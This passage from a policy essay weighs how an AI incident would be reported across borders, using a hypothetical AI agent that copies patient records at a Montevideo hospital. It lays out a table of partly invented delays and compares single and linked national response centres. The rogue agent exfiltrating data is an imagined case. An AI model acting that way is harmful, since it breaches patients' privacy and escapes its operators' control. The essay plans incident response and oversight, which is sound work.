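FIRST is the better model for making the first call about an AI incident, but a duty to notify like the convention's would better ensure that someone makes it. Such a duty would be less effective for AI than for nuclear accidents, because a state that hides an AI incident is less likely to be found out. Sweden could detect Chernobyl from its own territory, and scientists could trace the ruthenium from wind patterns, but most of the evidence of an AI incident sits in one company's logs.

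### One report, from Montevideo to California

Suppose the staff of the Uruguayan hospital notice at 6 p.m. on a Friday in January that something is copying patient records. It is 9 p.m. in Ireland and 10 p.m. in Brussels. In California it is 1 p.m., so the engineers who could stop the agent are still at their desks but will soon leave for the weekend.

The table shows the most obvious route for the report. Most of the times are invented, but the 36 hours come from the Medicare case, where OpenAI's message went unread for almost that long, and the 5.5 hours come from OpenAI's response to its own alert in July.

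| Hand-off | With contacts agreed beforehand | Without them | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to Uruguay's national CERT | 1 hour | 12 hours | Night staff think it is an ordinary fault |
| CERT to the cloud company in Ireland | 1 hour | 36 hours | The message goes to a public inbox |
| Cloud company works out which developer's model the agent is using | 2 hours | 24 hours | Lawyers ask whether it may examine a customer's machine |
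| Cloud company to a response centre in the United States | 30 minutes | 12 hours | Nobody knows whether the centre takes foreign reports |
| Response centre to the developer's duty engineer | 30 minutes | 8 hours | The centre has only a press office's number |
| Engineer finds and stops the agent | 1 hour | 5.5 hours | Nobody on duty has authority to stop it |
| **Total** | **6 hours** | **97.5 hours** | |

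Without preparation, the agent keeps running until Tuesday evening in Montevideo. Even the six-hour version ends at 7 p.m. in California, when the developer may have only on-call staff working.

The CERT could save time by calling the American centre and the cloud company at once. The centre would then send every developer the hospital's internet addresses and the times of the attack, and ask each to search for an agent that had contacted those addresses. If that search took two hours, the whole process would take four, and the engineers would stop the agent at 5 p.m. their time. This works only if the centre accepts foreign reports before anyone has shown that an American model is involved.

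Meanwhile, the cloud company can suspend the rented machine, which may stop the attack before anyone has identified the developer. The company should save a copy of the machine first, and responders should still look for anything the agent left elsewhere.

Police can get evidence preserved abroad faster than they can get an AI agent stopped there. Members of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, keep contact points open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve data. But the treaty applies to criminal investigations, and the hospital may not know whether anyone has committed a crime.

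### What a government can share about a secret model

The United States now treats some frontier models partly as security assets, with classified tests and limits on foreign testers. Admitting that such a model attacked a hospital would reveal that the model exists and some of what it can do, so an official might withhold the whole report.

The nuclear convention suggests how to avoid this. A government has to describe an accident's cause only as far as it is relevant to the release of radiation, so it can warn its neighbours without giving away a reactor's design. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, but the five recognised nuclear powers all declared that they would report them.

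A victim of an AI agent similarly needs to know when the attack happened, which addresses and accounts the agent used, what it took or changed, whether it has stopped, and how to look for anything it left behind. The government can supply this without naming the model or releasing the weights, test scores or prompts. Intelligence agencies already write reports in two parts so that they can release one and withhold the other. A centre could do the same, and routinely prepare the releasable part first.

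This separation fails in a capability leak. If thieves have a model that is unusually good at breaking into one kind of industrial software, a warning to the world's factories would also show hostile governments which software to search for flaws. The centre should therefore tell the software's maker first, then foreign CERTs as soon as there is a patch or a workaround. If the danger is biological, officials will probably tell allies much more than they tell everyone else, so a country like Uruguay would depend on one of those allies to pass the warning on.

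### One international centre or linked national ones

In theory, a single world centre is fastest. It needs two hand-offs, from the victim to the centre and from the centre to the developer. Linked national centres need three, because the victim calls its own country's CERT, which calls the centre in the developer's country, which calls the developer. If each hand-off has a 90% chance of working promptly, the whole chain works promptly 81% of the time (0.9²) with a single centre and 73% of the time (0.9³) with linked centres.

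That assumes a hospital in Montevideo is as likely to reach a distant world centre as its own CERT, which is probably untrue because of language differences and because few hospitals would have the centre's number. If the chance of a prompt first call fell to 60%, the world centre would succeed only 54% of the time. If victims instead called their own CERT, and it passed the report through the world centre and then the developer's national centre, there would be four hand-offs and a 66% chance of success.

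Linking national centres also takes less work than it sounds, because a report mainly has to reach the countries that have frontier developers. If three of 30 countries had them, the other 27 centres would need three links each, and the three would need links among themselves. That makes 84 links, compared with 435 if every centre were linked to every other.

A world centre with access to American developers' records would also face political obstacles. It would need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments, and neither seems close to giving it. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated when a reporter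 asked about the incident line (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

Linked national centres are therefore the better choice for now, with a small international relay for countries that have no direct link. The relay would keep the contact list, test the numbers without warning and forward reports in several languages. It would need no access to models and no power over developers, so governments would have less reason to object to it. FIRST has the most experience of running such a list, but it has suspended members in the past, which makes it a poor host for a list that has to include China. A UN agency or a neutral country's CERT would be more likely to keep every country on the list.
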